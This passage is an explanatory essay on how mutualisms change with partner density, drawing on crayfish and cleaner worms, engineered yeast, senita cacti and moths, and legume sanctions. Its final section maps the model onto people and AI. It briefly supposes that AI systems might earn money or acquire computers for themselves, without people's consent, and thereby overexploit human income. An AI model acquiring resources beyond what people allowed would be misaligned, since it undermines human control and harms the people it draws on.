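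Partner density also needs at least three levels, one of them zero. In the running example, with M₁ at 30, five partners help population 1, 90 make almost no difference and 120 harm it. A researcher who compared only one of these densities with zero could measure the effect correctly and conclude that the partner is a mutualist, that it has no effect or that it is a parasite, depending on the density chosen.

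*Reduced aggression and foraging efficiency of invasive signal crayfish (Pacifastacus leniusculus)* reports a ten-week growth trial that compared 40 crayfish with worms and 40 without. Each infested crayfish received 21 to 154 worms, depending on its size, to match the loads that wild crayfish carry. A trial with only these two treatments can show whether the usual number of worms helps or harms, but not whether half as many would be better.

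With three levels an experimenter can detect a hump. But a hump does not prove that the partner will eventually do harm, since the net effect can stay positive if the cost levels off too. This is so even when both level off at the same ceiling and the cost merely rises more slowly, as in a formula from Holland and colleagues:

net effect = g₁N/(1 + g₁N) − g₂N/(1 + g₂N)

Here N is the partner's density, and g₁ and g₂ set how fast the benefit and the cost accumulate. With the illustrative values g₁ = 1 and g₂ = 0.1, the net effect peaks at 0.52 near N = 3 and falls to 0.08 at N = 100, but never reaches zero. An experimenter who measured only the net effect at low densities could easily mistake this curve for one that later turns negative. Measuring the cost separately would show whether it is levelling off.

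Some costs remain when the partner is absent. If a plant makes the same amount of nectar whether or not anything drinks it, comparing plants with and without visitors does not measure that cost, because both groups incur it.

The partner's density may also change from the level the experimenter set. Thomas and Creed (2013), in *The effects of environmental context and initial density on symbiont populations*, varied the starting number of worms on crayfish and the amount of fouling, the microbes and debris that build up on a crayfish's body. Fouling affected the total number of worms, including young ones, more than the starting number did. Experimenters therefore need to keep counting the partner throughout the experiment and restore its density if necessary.

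The measured outcome should be as close as possible to population growth, which depends on survival and reproduction. Body growth is easier to measure but can lead to a different conclusion.

### Crayfish and their cleaners

Branchiobdellids are small worms that live on crayfish. In the species studied most, they appear to lay their eggs only there. They eat microbes and debris from the crayfish's shell and gills, and may eat the gills themselves when this food runs short (Farrell 2012, *Partner Control and Environmental Fouling in the Crayfish-Branchiobdellid Symbiosis*). The benefit to the crayfish levels off once its gills are clean, and the cost grows when there are too many worms for the available food.

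In *Complex effects in a cleaning symbiosis*, Creed, Brown and Rollins (2009) randomly assigned crayfish in the New River in North Carolina to carry 0, 4 or 12 worms. Crayfish with 4 worms grew the most, and those with 12 grew less than those with none. If the curve of growth against worm number has a single peak, the net effect on growth turns negative somewhere between 4 and 12 worms, and the marginal effect turns negative somewhere below 12. The experiment tested too few worm numbers to locate either point more precisely.

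But crayfish survived better in both groups with worms than in the group without. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 70 of 100 crayfish survive without worms and reach 15 grams each, while 80 of 100 survive with 12 worms and reach 14 grams. The survivors weigh 1,050 grams in total without worms and 1,120 grams with them, so the population has more biomass with worms even though each crayfish grows more slowly. Creed and colleagues described the interaction at 12 worms as a weak parasitism, which is true of growth but not of survival.

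The group ran three field experiments at different sites and with different species of crayfish and worm. In each, crayfish grew most with an intermediate number of worms. With the highest number, they sometimes grew less than crayfish without worms, but sometimes the difference was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that growth rises and then falls as worms become more numerous, but weaker evidence that their net effect becomes negative.

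The group also found more gill scars on crayfish that carried more worms. This is the closest these experiments came to measuring the cost separately, but nobody knows how much growth a crayfish loses for each scar, so scar counts cannot be subtracted from a measured benefit.

When Farrell wrote, nobody had tested whether worms affect reproduction. In her field survey, females with eggs or newly hatched young carried fewer worms than other females, and she thought these females had probably cleaned themselves before laying. That makes any direct effect of the worms on reproduction hard to detect in the wild.

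The switch density probably also differs between hosts. Farrell expects it to rise with body size, since larger crayfish carry more worms. Twelve worms per crayfish was high for the streams in the field experiments, but some large crayfish carry hundreds.

### How crayfish remove worms

Crayfish can reduce the number of worms they carry. Farrell put ten large worms on each of 17 New River crayfish (*Cambarus chasmodactylus*). Crayfish of this size usually carry 3 to 10 worms, including small ones. She watched each animal for 30 minutes and counted its worms over the next three days. The crayfish scratched and grabbed at the worms with their walking legs and removed some of them. Males removed more than females in the first half hour, but by the third day the numbers left on the two sexes did not differ significantly.

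She also put a single worm on each of 12 New River crayfish and 12 *Orconectes cristavarius*, which live in the same river. Within a day, five of the *O. cristavarius* had removed their worm, while all 12 New River crayfish still had theirs. This fits what she saw in the field, where only 10 of 171 *O. cristavarius* carried any worms.

Farrell suggests that *O. cristavarius* gains less from being cleaned because its blood is better at stopping bacteria. In laboratory tests, its blood inhibited the gut bacterium *E. coli* more strongly than the blood of the New River crayfish did. The difference was not statistically clear for a bacterium taken from crayfish gills, which is more relevant to fouling.

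Removal also makes harmful densities hard to find in nature. If crayfish remove worms before there are too many, a survey of wild crayfish will include few with so many worms that more would lower the net benefit. Young crayfish resist worms more than older ones, and Skelton (2015) argues in *Towards an understanding of symbiont natural history through studies of crayfish* that this change with age probably reflects a change in costs and benefits.

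In *Invasive Hosts and their Context-Dependent Relationships with Native Symbionts*, Lockett (2024) clipped the tips of the legs that crayfish use most for grooming, to limit their removal of worms. In the first of two laboratory experiments, 24 crayfish of two invasive species, one of them *O. cristavarius*, each received four worms and were kept for 89 days. Half of them had clipped legs, and the clipped *O. cristavarius* grew more than the unclipped ones. In the second experiment, crayfish received either six worms or none and were kept for 112 days. Clipped *O. cristavarius* grew without worms but had negative growth with six. Lockett concludes that this species benefits from a few worms but is harmed by more.

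The evidence for the benefit is weak. The first experiment had no group without worms, so it compared clipped crayfish with unclipped ones, and Lockett notes that the clipping itself may have stimulated moulting. The two worm numbers come from separate experiments in different years, which started with only five or six animals of each species per treatment. Seven of the 20 *O. cristavarius* in the second experiment died, although deaths were about as common without worms as with them. The second experiment suggests that six worms can harm a crayfish that has difficulty grooming, but the number of worms had no statistically detectable effect on gill scars, so the cause of the harm is uncertain.

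Experiments in tanks may also underestimate the benefit of cleaning, because cleaners help less when crayfish have fewer microbes to remove. Farrell found that crayfish with access to the stream bed had many more microbes on their gills than crayfish kept in stream water alone.

### Partners that give protection

The benefit of a protective partner depends on how many enemies are present. Becks and colleagues describe a gut parasite of *Daphnia*, a small freshwater crustacean, that affects how easily a harmful fungus infects its host. The gut parasite harms the *Daphnia* when the fungus and food are scarce, and helps when the fungus is common. An experimenter who varied only the density of the gut parasite could find either harm or benefit, depending on how much fungus was in the tank.

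Ants that guard treehoppers, small insects that feed on plant sap, provide field evidence for the curves in the two-way and one-way equations. According to Becks and colleagues, the protection levels off at high ant densities while the cost to the treehoppers keeps rising. But in their account of ants and aphids, crowding makes the interaction neutral or beneficial to only one side, rather than harmful. As ants become more numerous relative to aphids, each ant has less honeydew available, and the aphid population stops growing, followed by the ant population.

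A species can also do worse with a few partners than with none. Holland and colleagues note that when ants are rare, aphids may lose more by producing honeydew than they gain in protection. Researchers who compared only aphids without ants and aphids with very few could therefore classify ants as parasites and miss the benefit at higher densities.

### Two yeasts that feed each other

Hoek, Axelrod and colleagues (2016) reported the widest range of outcomes from a single experimental system in *Resource Availability Modulates the Cooperative and Competitive Nature of a Microbial Cross-Feeding Mutualism*. They used two engineered strains of baker's yeast. One cannot make the amino acid tryptophan but makes extra leucine, and the other does the reverse. Each strain leaks the amino acid the other needs.

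The yeast grew in small wells of liquid. Every day the researchers measured the density of each strain and moved a tenth of the culture into fresh medium, so a population had to multiply tenfold each day to maintain itself. Grown alone, the strain that needs tryptophan survived only with at least 2 micromoles of tryptophan per litre, and the strain that needs leucine survived only with at least 32 micromoles of leucine per litre. Grown together, the strains survived at lower concentrations.

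Hoek and colleagues used the solo-density test, comparing each strain's final density with and without its partner. Daily growth would not have shown whether the partner helped or harmed the strain, because dilution removes nine tenths of the population every day, and a settled population multiplies tenfold between dilutions in either case.

In the main experiment, the researchers tried 16 amino-acid levels, from none up to 200 micromoles of tryptophan and 1,600 of leucine per litre, always with eight times as much leucine as tryptophan. At each level they started cultures with six different proportions of the two strains and ran them for seven days. Some cultures' densities were still changing by then, so they estimated the final densities from the growth they had measured.

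With no added amino acids, both strains died out. As the supply increased, the strains first needed each other to survive. Then one needed the other while its partner merely benefited, and then both benefited but could live alone. At still higher levels, one strain gained while the other lost, then both lost, and finally one excluded the other. These shifts occurred without any change in the strains themselves. When the medium supplies plenty of amino acids, a partner's contribution helps little, but the partner still competes for sugar and other resources in the well.

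### The yeast model

Hoek and colleagues explained this sequence with two equations. X is the density of the tryptophan-needing strain, Y the density of the leucine-needing strain, and *a* the amount of added amino acids:

dX/dt = r₁X · (Y + *a*)/(Y + *a* + κ) · (1 − X − Y) − δX

dY/dt = r₂Y · (βX + *a*)/(βX + *a* + κ) · (1 − X − Y) − δY

The fraction in each equation is the effect of the amino acids a strain receives from its partner and from the medium, and it levels off as the amino acids increase. The term (1 − X − Y) is the room left for growth, and δ is the loss from dilution. The factor β allows the strain that needs tryptophan to supply more than its partner does.

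The researchers set r₁ to 1 and r₂ to 0.925, because the leucine-needing strain grew about 7.5 percent less well when amino acids were abundant. They set β to 2 because that strain nevertheless dominated many of the mixed cultures. The other values are κ = 0.12 and δ = 0.5. Solving the equations with these values gives the following densities, as fractions of the most the well could hold:

| Added amino acids, *a* | X alone | Y alone | X together | Y together | Outcome |
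|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Both die out |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.15 | Each needs the other |
| 0.13 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.16 | Y needs X, and X benefits |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.17 | Both benefit |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | Y benefits and X loses |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.16 | Both lose |
| 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0 | X excludes Y |

The predicted order matches the experiment. Hoek and colleagues chose β to fit what they had already seen, but they had tested only a few amino-acid levels in detail when the model predicted the full sequence. The order also stays the same over a wide range of dilution rates. One mismatch is that at high amino-acid levels the leucine-needing strain reached a higher density alone than the other strain did, whereas the model predicts the reverse.

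This is an environmental switch. From *a* = 0.10 to *a* = 0.30, the density of Y in the mixed culture stays between 0.15 and 0.17, but Y goes from essential to harmful for X as the value of what it supplies changes.

The same equations also contain a density-driven switch, which the experiment did not test directly. If X and *a* stay fixed, the net effect of Y on the growth of X turns negative when

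Y = κ(1 − X)/(*a* + κ) − *a*

With X at 0.15, this happens at a Y of 0.36 when *a* is 0.10, and at 0.12 when *a* is 0.20. The marginal effect turns negative at lower densities of Y, about 0.14 and 0.05 respectively. Once *a* exceeds about 0.27, even the first few cells of Y are harmful. A richer environment lowers both densities at which the effect changes sign, as richer soil did in Neuhauser and Fargione's plant–fungus model.

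In the yeast equations, supplying an amino acid does not reduce a strain's growth, and all the harm comes from competition for room, whereas in Holland and DeAngelis's equations a population loses growth because its partner consumes what it supplies. The two yeast strains are genetically almost identical, so they compete for nearly everything. Hoek and colleagues found in simulations that strains with less overlap in their needs would remain mutualists over a wider range of conditions.

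### How the yeast cultures collapse

In the yeast model, both strains die out when *a* falls below about 0.082. Just above that value their combined density is still 0.18, so the population disappears suddenly, at a fold like the collapse point in the one-way example. But the supplier in the one-way example dies out because it has too many consumers, whereas the yeast strains die out because they receive too little from each other and from the medium.

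To see how cultures approach their final state, Hoek and colleagues started them from 48 combinations of total density and strain ratio at each of three amino-acid levels. At the lowest level, 1 micromole of tryptophan and 8 of leucine per litre, the strains quickly reached equal numbers. Cultures that had started dense enough then grew slowly towards coexistence, while those that had started too sparse or too unbalanced died out.

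In the model, the abundant strain declines after an unbalanced start, as obligate species do when their partners are too few, although such a start might look like overexploitation. For example, if *a* is 0.09, Y starts at 0.3 and X is very rare, X grows at a per-capita rate of about 0.04 while Y shrinks at about 0.22.

The experiment also provides a possible warning of collapse, because a system recovers from disturbance more slowly as it nears a collapse point. When amino acids were scarce, the ratio of the strains settled quickly and their total density settled slowly. When amino acids were abundant, at 32 and 256 micromoles per litre, the total settled quickly, but the ratio had still not settled after five days. An observer could therefore tell whether a culture was closer to collapsing or to losing one strain, without growing either strain alone. However, Hoek and colleagues compared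 cultures at fixed amino acid levels and did not test whether the signal would come early enough to save a culture whose supply was running down.

### The hump, the sign change and the collapse

By setting the partner's density, experimenters have observed a hump-shaped response, most clearly in crayfish growth. The evidence that more partners can make the net effect negative is weaker, because it comes from some of the same experiments and does not extend to survival. In the yeast experiment, the net effect clearly changed sign, but the amino-acid supply caused the change.

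None of these experiments shows an overabundant partner driving the other population to extinction. The crayfish experiments could not have shown it, because the researchers set the number of worms on each crayfish and measured individuals over weeks or months. Observing such an extinction would require letting both populations change for many generations while one became steadily more abundant.

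The yeast could provide a first test of whether a population can die out because a partner it cannot live without has become too numerous. Hoek and colleagues always added both amino acids in the same ratio. If someone added plenty of leucine but no tryptophan, the leucine-needing strain (Y) could grow without its partner, while the tryptophan-needing strain (X) would still depend on Y entirely. According to the equations, Y would settle at a density of 0.46, leaving X so little room that it could replace only 0.43 of its density per unit of time, less than the 0.5 it loses to dilution. X would die out, though from crowding rather than consumption. If the experimenter kept removing Y to hold it at 0.25, X could replace 0.507 and would just survive.

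## Keeping the partner's numbers in the beneficial range

In the yeast experiment just proposed, one strain survives only because the experimenter keeps removing the other. The one-way example shows how much removal a supplier needs and how quickly that amount grows if none is done.

Suppose the pair has settled at r₂ = 0.30, with 60 units of the supplier, M₁, and 90 of the consumer, M₂. A new source of food then raises r₂ to 0.50. M₂ climbs to about 110, but M₁ can support at most 101.5, so M₁ dies out after about 18.5 time units.

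Continually removing a constant share of M₂ lowers its per-capita growth by that share, just as a lower r₂ would. To bring growth back below the collapse point of 0.419, a manager has to remove slightly more than 0.08 of M₂ per unit of time, or about 8 units. That keeps M₂ just below 101.5 and prevents M₁ from collapsing.

At this minimum, M₁ settles so close to the saddle that a small loss would push it past. If she removes 0.2 instead, the populations return to 60 and 90, and M₁ could suddenly lose about half its numbers and still recover.

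### Why acting late costs more

The table shows the collapse when nobody intervenes. For each density of M₁, it gives the density that M₂ must stay below for M₁ to grow again, and the removal rate needed to hold M₂ there.

| M₁ has fallen to | Time since r₂ rose | M₂ must be below | Removal rate to hold it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 8 | 101.5 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 15 | 90.6 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 17 | 70.8 | 0.38 |
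| 10 | 18 | 41.0 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 18 | 22.3 | 0.84 |

For most of this time M₁ looks healthy. It stays above its solo density of 30 for 15 of the 18.5 time units, and M₂'s net effect on it remains positive until about time 13. When M₁ falls below 30, the manager has only about three time units left.

Acting late requires a larger reduction in M₂ because the surplus growth that supports M₁'s consumers shrinks as M₁ declines. When M₁ is at a density of 5, its surplus is just over 4 units per unit of time, enough for about 22 consumers instead of 101, while M₂ is still near 109.

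The manager would therefore have to remove about 87 consumers, four fifths of the total, almost at once. If she only set the removal rate to 0.84, M₂ would shrink at a per-capita rate of about 0.9 while M₁ shrank at 3.2, and M₁ would be gone in about a third of a unit of time. Removing the cause by returning r₂ to 0.30 can also come too late. If M₁ has already fallen to 30, it still dies out because M₂ declines too slowly.

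If the cull succeeds, she can let M₂ increase as M₁ recovers, but she must keep the removal rate above 0.08 while r₂ stays at 0.50. If M₁ has already died out, a small reintroduced population will grow only if M₂ is below about 1.2. Like the earlier threshold for newcomers, that figure depends heavily on the low value of e₁.

M₁ may also arrive from elsewhere. *Dynamics of mutualist populations that are demographically open* (Thompson, Nisbet and Schmitt, 2006) describes earlier field work on fish and shrimp in which immigration prevented a population from collapsing. In the running example, an inflow of slightly more than 1.6 units of M₁ per unit of time would hold M₁ near 45 without any removal of M₂. Once M₁ is down to 5, the inflow would have to be about 16.

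### Four levers

Removing partners is one of four ways to prevent the collapse. The other three are for the supplier to give each partner less (lower b₁), for the supplier to get more from the exchange (higher a₁₂), and for the partner to gain less from other sources (lower r₂). The table starts from r₂ = 0.50 and changes each of these three parameters by a fifth, with the removal rate set at a fifth of r₂. The switch densities are for M₁ = 30.

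| Lever | M₁ settles at | M₂ settles at | Marginal switch | Net switch | Collapse at r₂ = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 4.9 | 90.6 | 0.42 |
| Remove 0.1 of M₂ per unit of time | 51 | 100 | 4.9 | 90.6 | 0.52 |
| Lower b₁ to 0.16 | 61 | 110 | 5.5 | 113 | 0.67 |
| Raise a₁₂ to 0.72 | 71 | 110 | 5.4 | 109 | 0.71 |
| Lower r₂ to 0.40 | 51 | 100 | 4.9 | 90.6 | 0.42 |

Removing partners and closing off their other food source both leave the two switch densities unchanged, because neither appears in the equation for M₁. Both bring M₂ down to a level that M₁ can support. Removal has to continue for as long as r₂ stays high, whereas closing off the other food source deals with the cause. Crayfish use removal when they pick worms off their own shells.

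The middle two levers raise the number of partners that M₁ can support, so M₁ does better even though M₂ stays near 110. A smaller change, either lowering b₁ to 0.185 or raising a₁₂ to 0.636, would be enough to avoid collapse. The table does not show which lever is easiest to use, because changing one quantity by a fifth may be much harder than changing another by a fifth.

How well a cut in supply works depends on how the partner responds. In Holland and DeAngelis's equations, b₁ affects only the supplier's loss, and the consumer's gain has a separate parameter. A real consumer that received less would probably grow less too, in which case a cut of about 5 percent would prevent the collapse. But the consumer may also do less in return. If a 10 percent cut in supply reduces the service by 10 percent, the number of consumers that M₁ can support falls from 101.5 to about 98, and the cut makes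 things worse unless M₂'s growth slows enough to compensate. The same question arises for a website that limits what an AI company's crawler may collect, if the company's products also send it visitors.

Cutting supply has the advantage of speed, because it relieves M₁ before any consumer has died. With M₁ at 5 and M₂ near 109, cutting supply by about four fifths would stop the decline at once, whereas the benefit would have to rise more than sixfold to do the same. Raising the benefit also makes a later collapse harder to anticipate, because M₁ would then fall from a density of about 51 instead of 45.

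### The senita cactus and its moth

The senita cactus of the Sonoran Desert depends on a moth whose larvae eat its seeds. *The evolution of obligate pollination mutualisms* describes how the female collects pollen on special scales on her abdomen, places it on the flower's stigma and lays a single egg on a petal. The larva spends six days eating the developing seeds, then leaves the fruit and pupates in a branch. The plant drops the damaged fruit, so it loses a whole fruit for each larva that survives.

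The cactus also drops many young fruits that moths have pollinated, and any egg or larva inside dies. Holland and colleagues used a model to ask whether this loss of fruit could benefit the plant. In one version, moths lay eggs only in flowers they have pollinated. If *x* is the number of moths per flower, moths pollinate a fraction 1 − e⁻⁴ˣ of the flowers, and larvae destroy the fruit of a fraction 1 − e⁻²ˣ. Without abortion, the fraction that produces mature fruit is

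e⁻²ˣ − e⁻⁴ˣ

This rises to a quarter of all flowers at 0.35 moths per flower and then falls. If the cactus aborts a fraction *A* of its fruit at random, the fraction that matures is multiplied by 1 − *A*, and so is the number of new moths. With the values that Holland and colleagues chose, the moth population settles where (1 − *A*)(1 − e⁻²ˣ) = *x*. They compared no abortion with a rate of 30 percent, and solving their equations for other rates as well gives:

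| Fruit aborted | Moths per flower | Flowers that produce mature fruit | Cacti |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 16.2% | 321 |
| 21% | 0.50 | 18.4% | 378 |
| 30% | 0.36 | 17.5% | 355 |
| 40% | 0.19 | 12.9% | 236 |
| 50% or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without fruit abortion, there are more than twice as many moths per flower as is best for the cactus. Aborting 30 percent of the fruit halves the moth population and increases the number of cacti. Aborting half the fruit wipes out the moths, and the cacti then die out for lack of pollination. Holland and DeAngelis (2001), in *Population dynamics and the ecological stability of obligate pollination mutualisms*, also warned that abortion can destabilize the pollinator population.

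The model above assumes that eggs fall on flowers at random, so some flowers escape. Real senita moths spread their eggs evenly. When Holland and colleagues added this to the model, the two species could coexist without fruit abortion only if moths had an exceptionally high death rate. Otherwise, the moths multiplied until their larvae destroyed every fruit, and both species died out. An abortion rate of 45 percent made coexistence stable.

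### What field tests found

Holland, Bronstein and DeAngelis (2004), in *Testing hypotheses for excess flower production and low fruit-to-flower ratios*, studied senita cacti at Organ Pipe Cactus National Monument in Arizona. About 38 percent of naturally pollinated flowers began to form fruit. Adding pollen by hand did not raise that share, so the plants apparently lacked the resources to develop more fruit. The moths survive there even though most flowers fail, so the table's 50 percent limit should not be read as a prediction for real cacti.

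The researchers also tested whether the cactus drops the fruits that contain the most eggs. On each of nine plants, they put zero, one, two, three or four eggs on different flowers, with one flower per treatment. Fruit set was 67, 44, 22, 56 and 67 percent, and the differences were not statistically significant. With only nine flowers per treatment, the test could have missed a moderate preference, but fruit set did not decline steadily as the number of eggs increased. Holland and colleagues point out that selective abortion could harm the cactus. A flower usually has one egg or none, so a cactus that dropped every fruit with an egg could destroy the moth population it needs.

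The plant may produce surplus flowers for another reason. Moths take pollen from nearly every flower they visit, and plants with more flowers attract more moths, so extra flowers probably help a cactus father seeds on other plants. Fewer moths could then be a side effect of competition for pollination. Holland and colleagues think both explanations may be true and say it is hard to separate them in the field.

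Fruit abortion also creates a free-rider problem, because if one cactus aborts fruit and the moth population falls, its neighbours benefit without giving up any fruit of their own. Holland and DeAngelis (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary conditions for fruit abortion to regulate pollinating seed-eaters*, found that abortion benefits the plant most when its effect on moths stays local. It also helps if the plant lives much longer than the moths and if the offspring of the larva in an aborted fruit would have destroyed more than one fruit. *Evolutionary stability of mutualism* extends the argument to the surplus flowers, and its model shows that plants can do best by producing them at the expense of fruit.

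The evidence from yucca plants, which have a similar relationship with moths, is less favourable. *Re-evaluating the role of selective abscission in moth/yucca mutualisms* (Shapiro and Addicott, 2004) found that 95.5 percent of moth eggs died because the plant dropped the flowers they were in, but that the death rate was no higher on flower stalks where moths had laid more eggs per flower. A factor limits a population if it lowers the population's density, and regulates it if the per-capita loss rises as the population grows. Shapiro and Addicott concluded that dropping flowers may limit moth numbers but is not a general explanation of what regulates them.

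This objection matters less if something else also regulates the partner. In the running example, a constant removal rate is enough because M₂ also slows its own growth through crowding. In the senita model, a shortage of flowers limits the moths. Without either check, a constant loss too small to stop the partner's growth only delays its rise above the beneficial range.

A partner may also weaken this control. Song, Stöcklin and colleagues (2016, *Oviposition by mutualistic seed-consuming pollinators reduces fruit abortion*) studied a Himalayan plant pollinated by flies whose larvae eat its seeds. Flowers that contained fly eggs were less likely to abort than those without. For the senita, the population-level effect was still an open question when the National Science Foundation (2008) funded a project to examine how the two species' densities affect each other and whether this prevents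 overexploitation.

### Legumes and poorly performing bacteria

Peas, beans and other legumes house bacteria called rhizobia in nodules, small organs on their roots. The plant supplies carbon, and the bacteria fix nitrogen from the air, turning it into a form the plant can use. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* gives two reasons why bacteria that fix no nitrogen might spread. Plants pick up rhizobia from the soil instead of inheriting them from a parent, so the bacteria can do well even when their current host does badly. A plant also usually hosts several strains, so a strain that fixes no nitrogen can live on the plant's carbon while the others supply the nitrogen.

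In *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism*, Kiers and colleagues (2003) tested whether soybeans respond to such bacteria. They replaced the nitrogen around some nodules with argon, so that normally cooperative bacteria had almost nothing to fix. These bacteria reproduced less than those in nodules with ordinary air. Because the bacteria were the same, the difference suggested a *sanction*, a cut in support that depends on what the partner delivers.

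A later review, *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis*, distinguishes sanctions, in which the plant actively penalizes poor nodules, from partner selection, in which it favours certain strains before a nodule is established. It describes the evidence for sanctions as less clear. In *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025) tested sanctions in three ways: with bacteria that could not fix nitrogen, with argon in place of nitrogen, and with fertilizer that made the bacteria's contribution unnecessary. They report that the plant represses the nodule's symbiotic functions and activates its defences.

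Sanctions may also be too coarse to catch every cheat. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, found that peas sanction whole nodules rather than single cells, so a poor strain might escape by sharing a nodule with a good one. Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?*, point out that plants need to detect small differences between strains if a slightly worse strain can gain by putting more of its resources into reproduction. *Managing Friends and Foes* reports a trade-off between sanctions in mixed nodules and defence against other enemies, so a plant under attack may be less able to impose sanctions.

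### Too many partners or too many cheats

Sanctions raise the average quality of partners, while random fruit abortion reduces their number regardless of quality. Sanctions can fail if the supplier's problem is too many partners, and random abortion can fail if the problem is poor-quality partners.

Suppose 30 units of M₁ have 120 partners, half of which are cheats that take the usual amount and give nothing. The 60 honest partners provide a benefit of 0.597 and all 120 take 0.792, so the net effect is −0.195. If honest partners replaced all the cheats, the net effect would barely change, to −0.194, because the benefit has already levelled off. Removing 60 partners at random instead would raise it to +0.198.

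A sanction that cuts off the cheats' supply would do about as well, with a net effect of +0.201, but only if honest partners do not multiply and replace them. Partner quality matters more when partners are scarce. With one honest partner and one cheat, the net effect is +0.448, and replacing the cheat with an honest partner raises it to +0.509. Removing a partner at random instead would risk losing the honest one, the only one that helps.

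Random abortion, by contrast, does not select against moths that fail to pollinate. A senita moth that laid eggs in flowers other moths had pollinated, without pollinating any herself, would not lose a larger share of her eggs than a moth that pollinated. If skipping pollination saved her time or energy, such moths could spread even while abortion kept the number of moths at a level the cactus could support.

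## Applying the model to people and AI systems

Ecologists can count the moths on a cactus, but nobody has settled how to count AI systems or what should represent people in the equations. Both choices affect what the model predicts.

### What to count

AI density could mean the number of running copies, the computing power they use, or the money people spend on them. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) count active systems that can help add further systems. They count a controller with several subagents as one unit when they act together. This definition suits questions about how fast a population grows. But a small model on a laptop and a large one that fills a rack of servers each count as one, although the large one uses far more electricity. Crawley and Tanaka therefore assume that the mix of systems stays the same as their number changes.

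Computing power follows electricity use more closely, so it fits a cost that rises in proportion to M₂, but it is a poorer guide to the benefit. If engineers make the software twice as efficient, the same computers provide twice the service, and a switch density calculated in units of computing power is out of date. Spending measures what people pay but leaves out free services and anything that AI companies take without paying.

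Head count is a nearly useless measure for people, because if a country's income halved, its population a year later would be almost the same. M₁ therefore has to be people's income or, more broadly, their welfare. The solo density becomes the income they would have without AI, and extinction becomes destitution. Income is easier to measure than welfare, but it leaves out the value of free services and the loss of skills.

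Total income also doesn't show who receives it. If 90 workers each lose 10 and 10 owners of AI companies each gain 120, the total rises by 300 even though 90% of the people are worse off. The model can describe harm to most people only if M₁ excludes the owners.

### What each side gives

In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) lists what people and AI systems need from each other. AI systems depend on people for data, energy, maintenance and legal permission, among other things, and people use AI for memory, search, prediction and automation. Because people mostly supply resources and AI supplies services, the one-way equations fit better, with people as the plant and AI as the pollinator. AI could then overexploit people, but not the reverse. A company pays to run a free chatbot, but that resembles the foraging time a guarding ant gives up, which needs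 no separate cost term.

Electricity and attention fit the supplier's cost term well, because nobody can use the same kilowatt-hour or the same hour twice. Data fit badly, because a web page is still there after a company copies it, and the page's owner loses something only if readers then ask the AI instead of visiting.

The consumer's own growth rate, r₂, becomes the rate at which AI would grow without purchases or consent from the people whose income M₁ measures. This growth could come from AI companies selling to one another, from governments or wealthy owners, or from AI systems that earn money or acquire computers for themselves. Only the last requires AI systems to act on their own.

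| In the model | For people and AI systems | What the translation loses |
|---|---|---|
| M₁ | People's income or welfare | How people share it |
| Solo density | Income people would have without AI | This baseline moves as the economy grows |
| M₂ | Computing power that runs AI | Gains in efficiency |
| Benefit to M₁ | Income growth from AI services | Services that people value but do not pay for |
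| Cost to M₁ | Income growth lost through AI's use of money, electricity, data and attention | Copying data does not use it up |
| M₂'s gain from M₁ | AI growth that people's custom pays for | Companies build ahead of their revenue |
| r₂ | AI growth without people's custom or consent | A government contract and a stolen server count alike |
| Extinction of M₁ | Destitution | People can live on savings, aid or shares in AI companies |

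### The threat in the model's terms

In the one-way example, people's income would be 30 without AI. With AI it is still 49 when r₂ is 0.41, just before the collapse at 0.419.

A survey taken at r₂ = 0.41 would find people more than 60 percent better off than they would be without AI, and they would be right to refuse an offer to switch off all AI. But the marginal effect of AI is already negative at that point, so they would be better off with less of it. Comparing life with and without AI would not reveal this, or how close the collapse was.

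People get so little warning only if they depend heavily on AI, which in the model means that AI can add more to their income growth than they would generate alone.

None of these numbers describe real economies. The model shows that a large net benefit is compatible with an approaching collapse, but it cannot predict how likely the collapse is. That depends on how AI systems and their owners respond as people grow poorer.

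### What happens as people grow poorer

The sudden collapse depends on each unit of AI taking almost the same amount from people until people have hardly anything left. In the equations, AI also gets almost the full benefit of having people as customers until then. Both assumptions are doubtful for an economy, where poorer customers buy less.

In the table, each assumption is replaced with a proportional one. When AI's take is proportional to income, the loss equals that in the original model at an income of 30. When AI growth is proportional to income, the growth equals that in the original model at an income of 60.

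| AI's take as people grow poorer | AI growth as people grow poorer | Income at r₂ = 0.30 | Income at r₂ = 0.50 | As r₂ keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly falls | Hardly falls | 60 | 0 | Sudden collapse from 45 at r₂ = 0.42 |
| Hardly falls | Falls with income | 60 | 50 | Sudden collapse from 35 at r₂ = 0.62 |
| Falls with income | Hardly falls | 31 | 18 | Gradual decline, below 30 from r₂ = 0.31 |
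| Falls with income | Falls with income | 42 | 34 | Gradual decline, below 30 from r₂ = 0.61 |

Whether people get a warning therefore depends on whether AI's take shrinks with their income.

AI's dependence on people's spending affects how much outside growth (r₂) is needed to cause the harm. In the original equations, collapse occurs when r₂ makes up about two fifths of AI's growth before crowding. If AI's growth falls in step with people's income, r₂ has to make up nearly two thirds.

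Different rows may fit different resources. A household that loses income can cancel a subscription, which reduces both what AI takes and what AI companies earn. But a data centre does not draw less power when nearby households become poorer, and any increase it causes in the price of electricity takes a larger share of a poorer household's budget. AI companies also keep the data they have collected, whatever happens to the people who wrote it.

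Work is harder to fit into the model. If an AI system can do a job for less than the worker's wage, the wage may fall until the worker is cheaper again. That would slow job losses as people grew poorer, but the losses might stop only at a wage too low to live on.

AI companies that sell to other businesses can still depend on ordinary people for revenue, because those businesses need customers. This dependence weakens if governments, wealthy owners or other AI companies become the main buyers. In the model, that change is a rise in r₂.

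### Leaving the exchange

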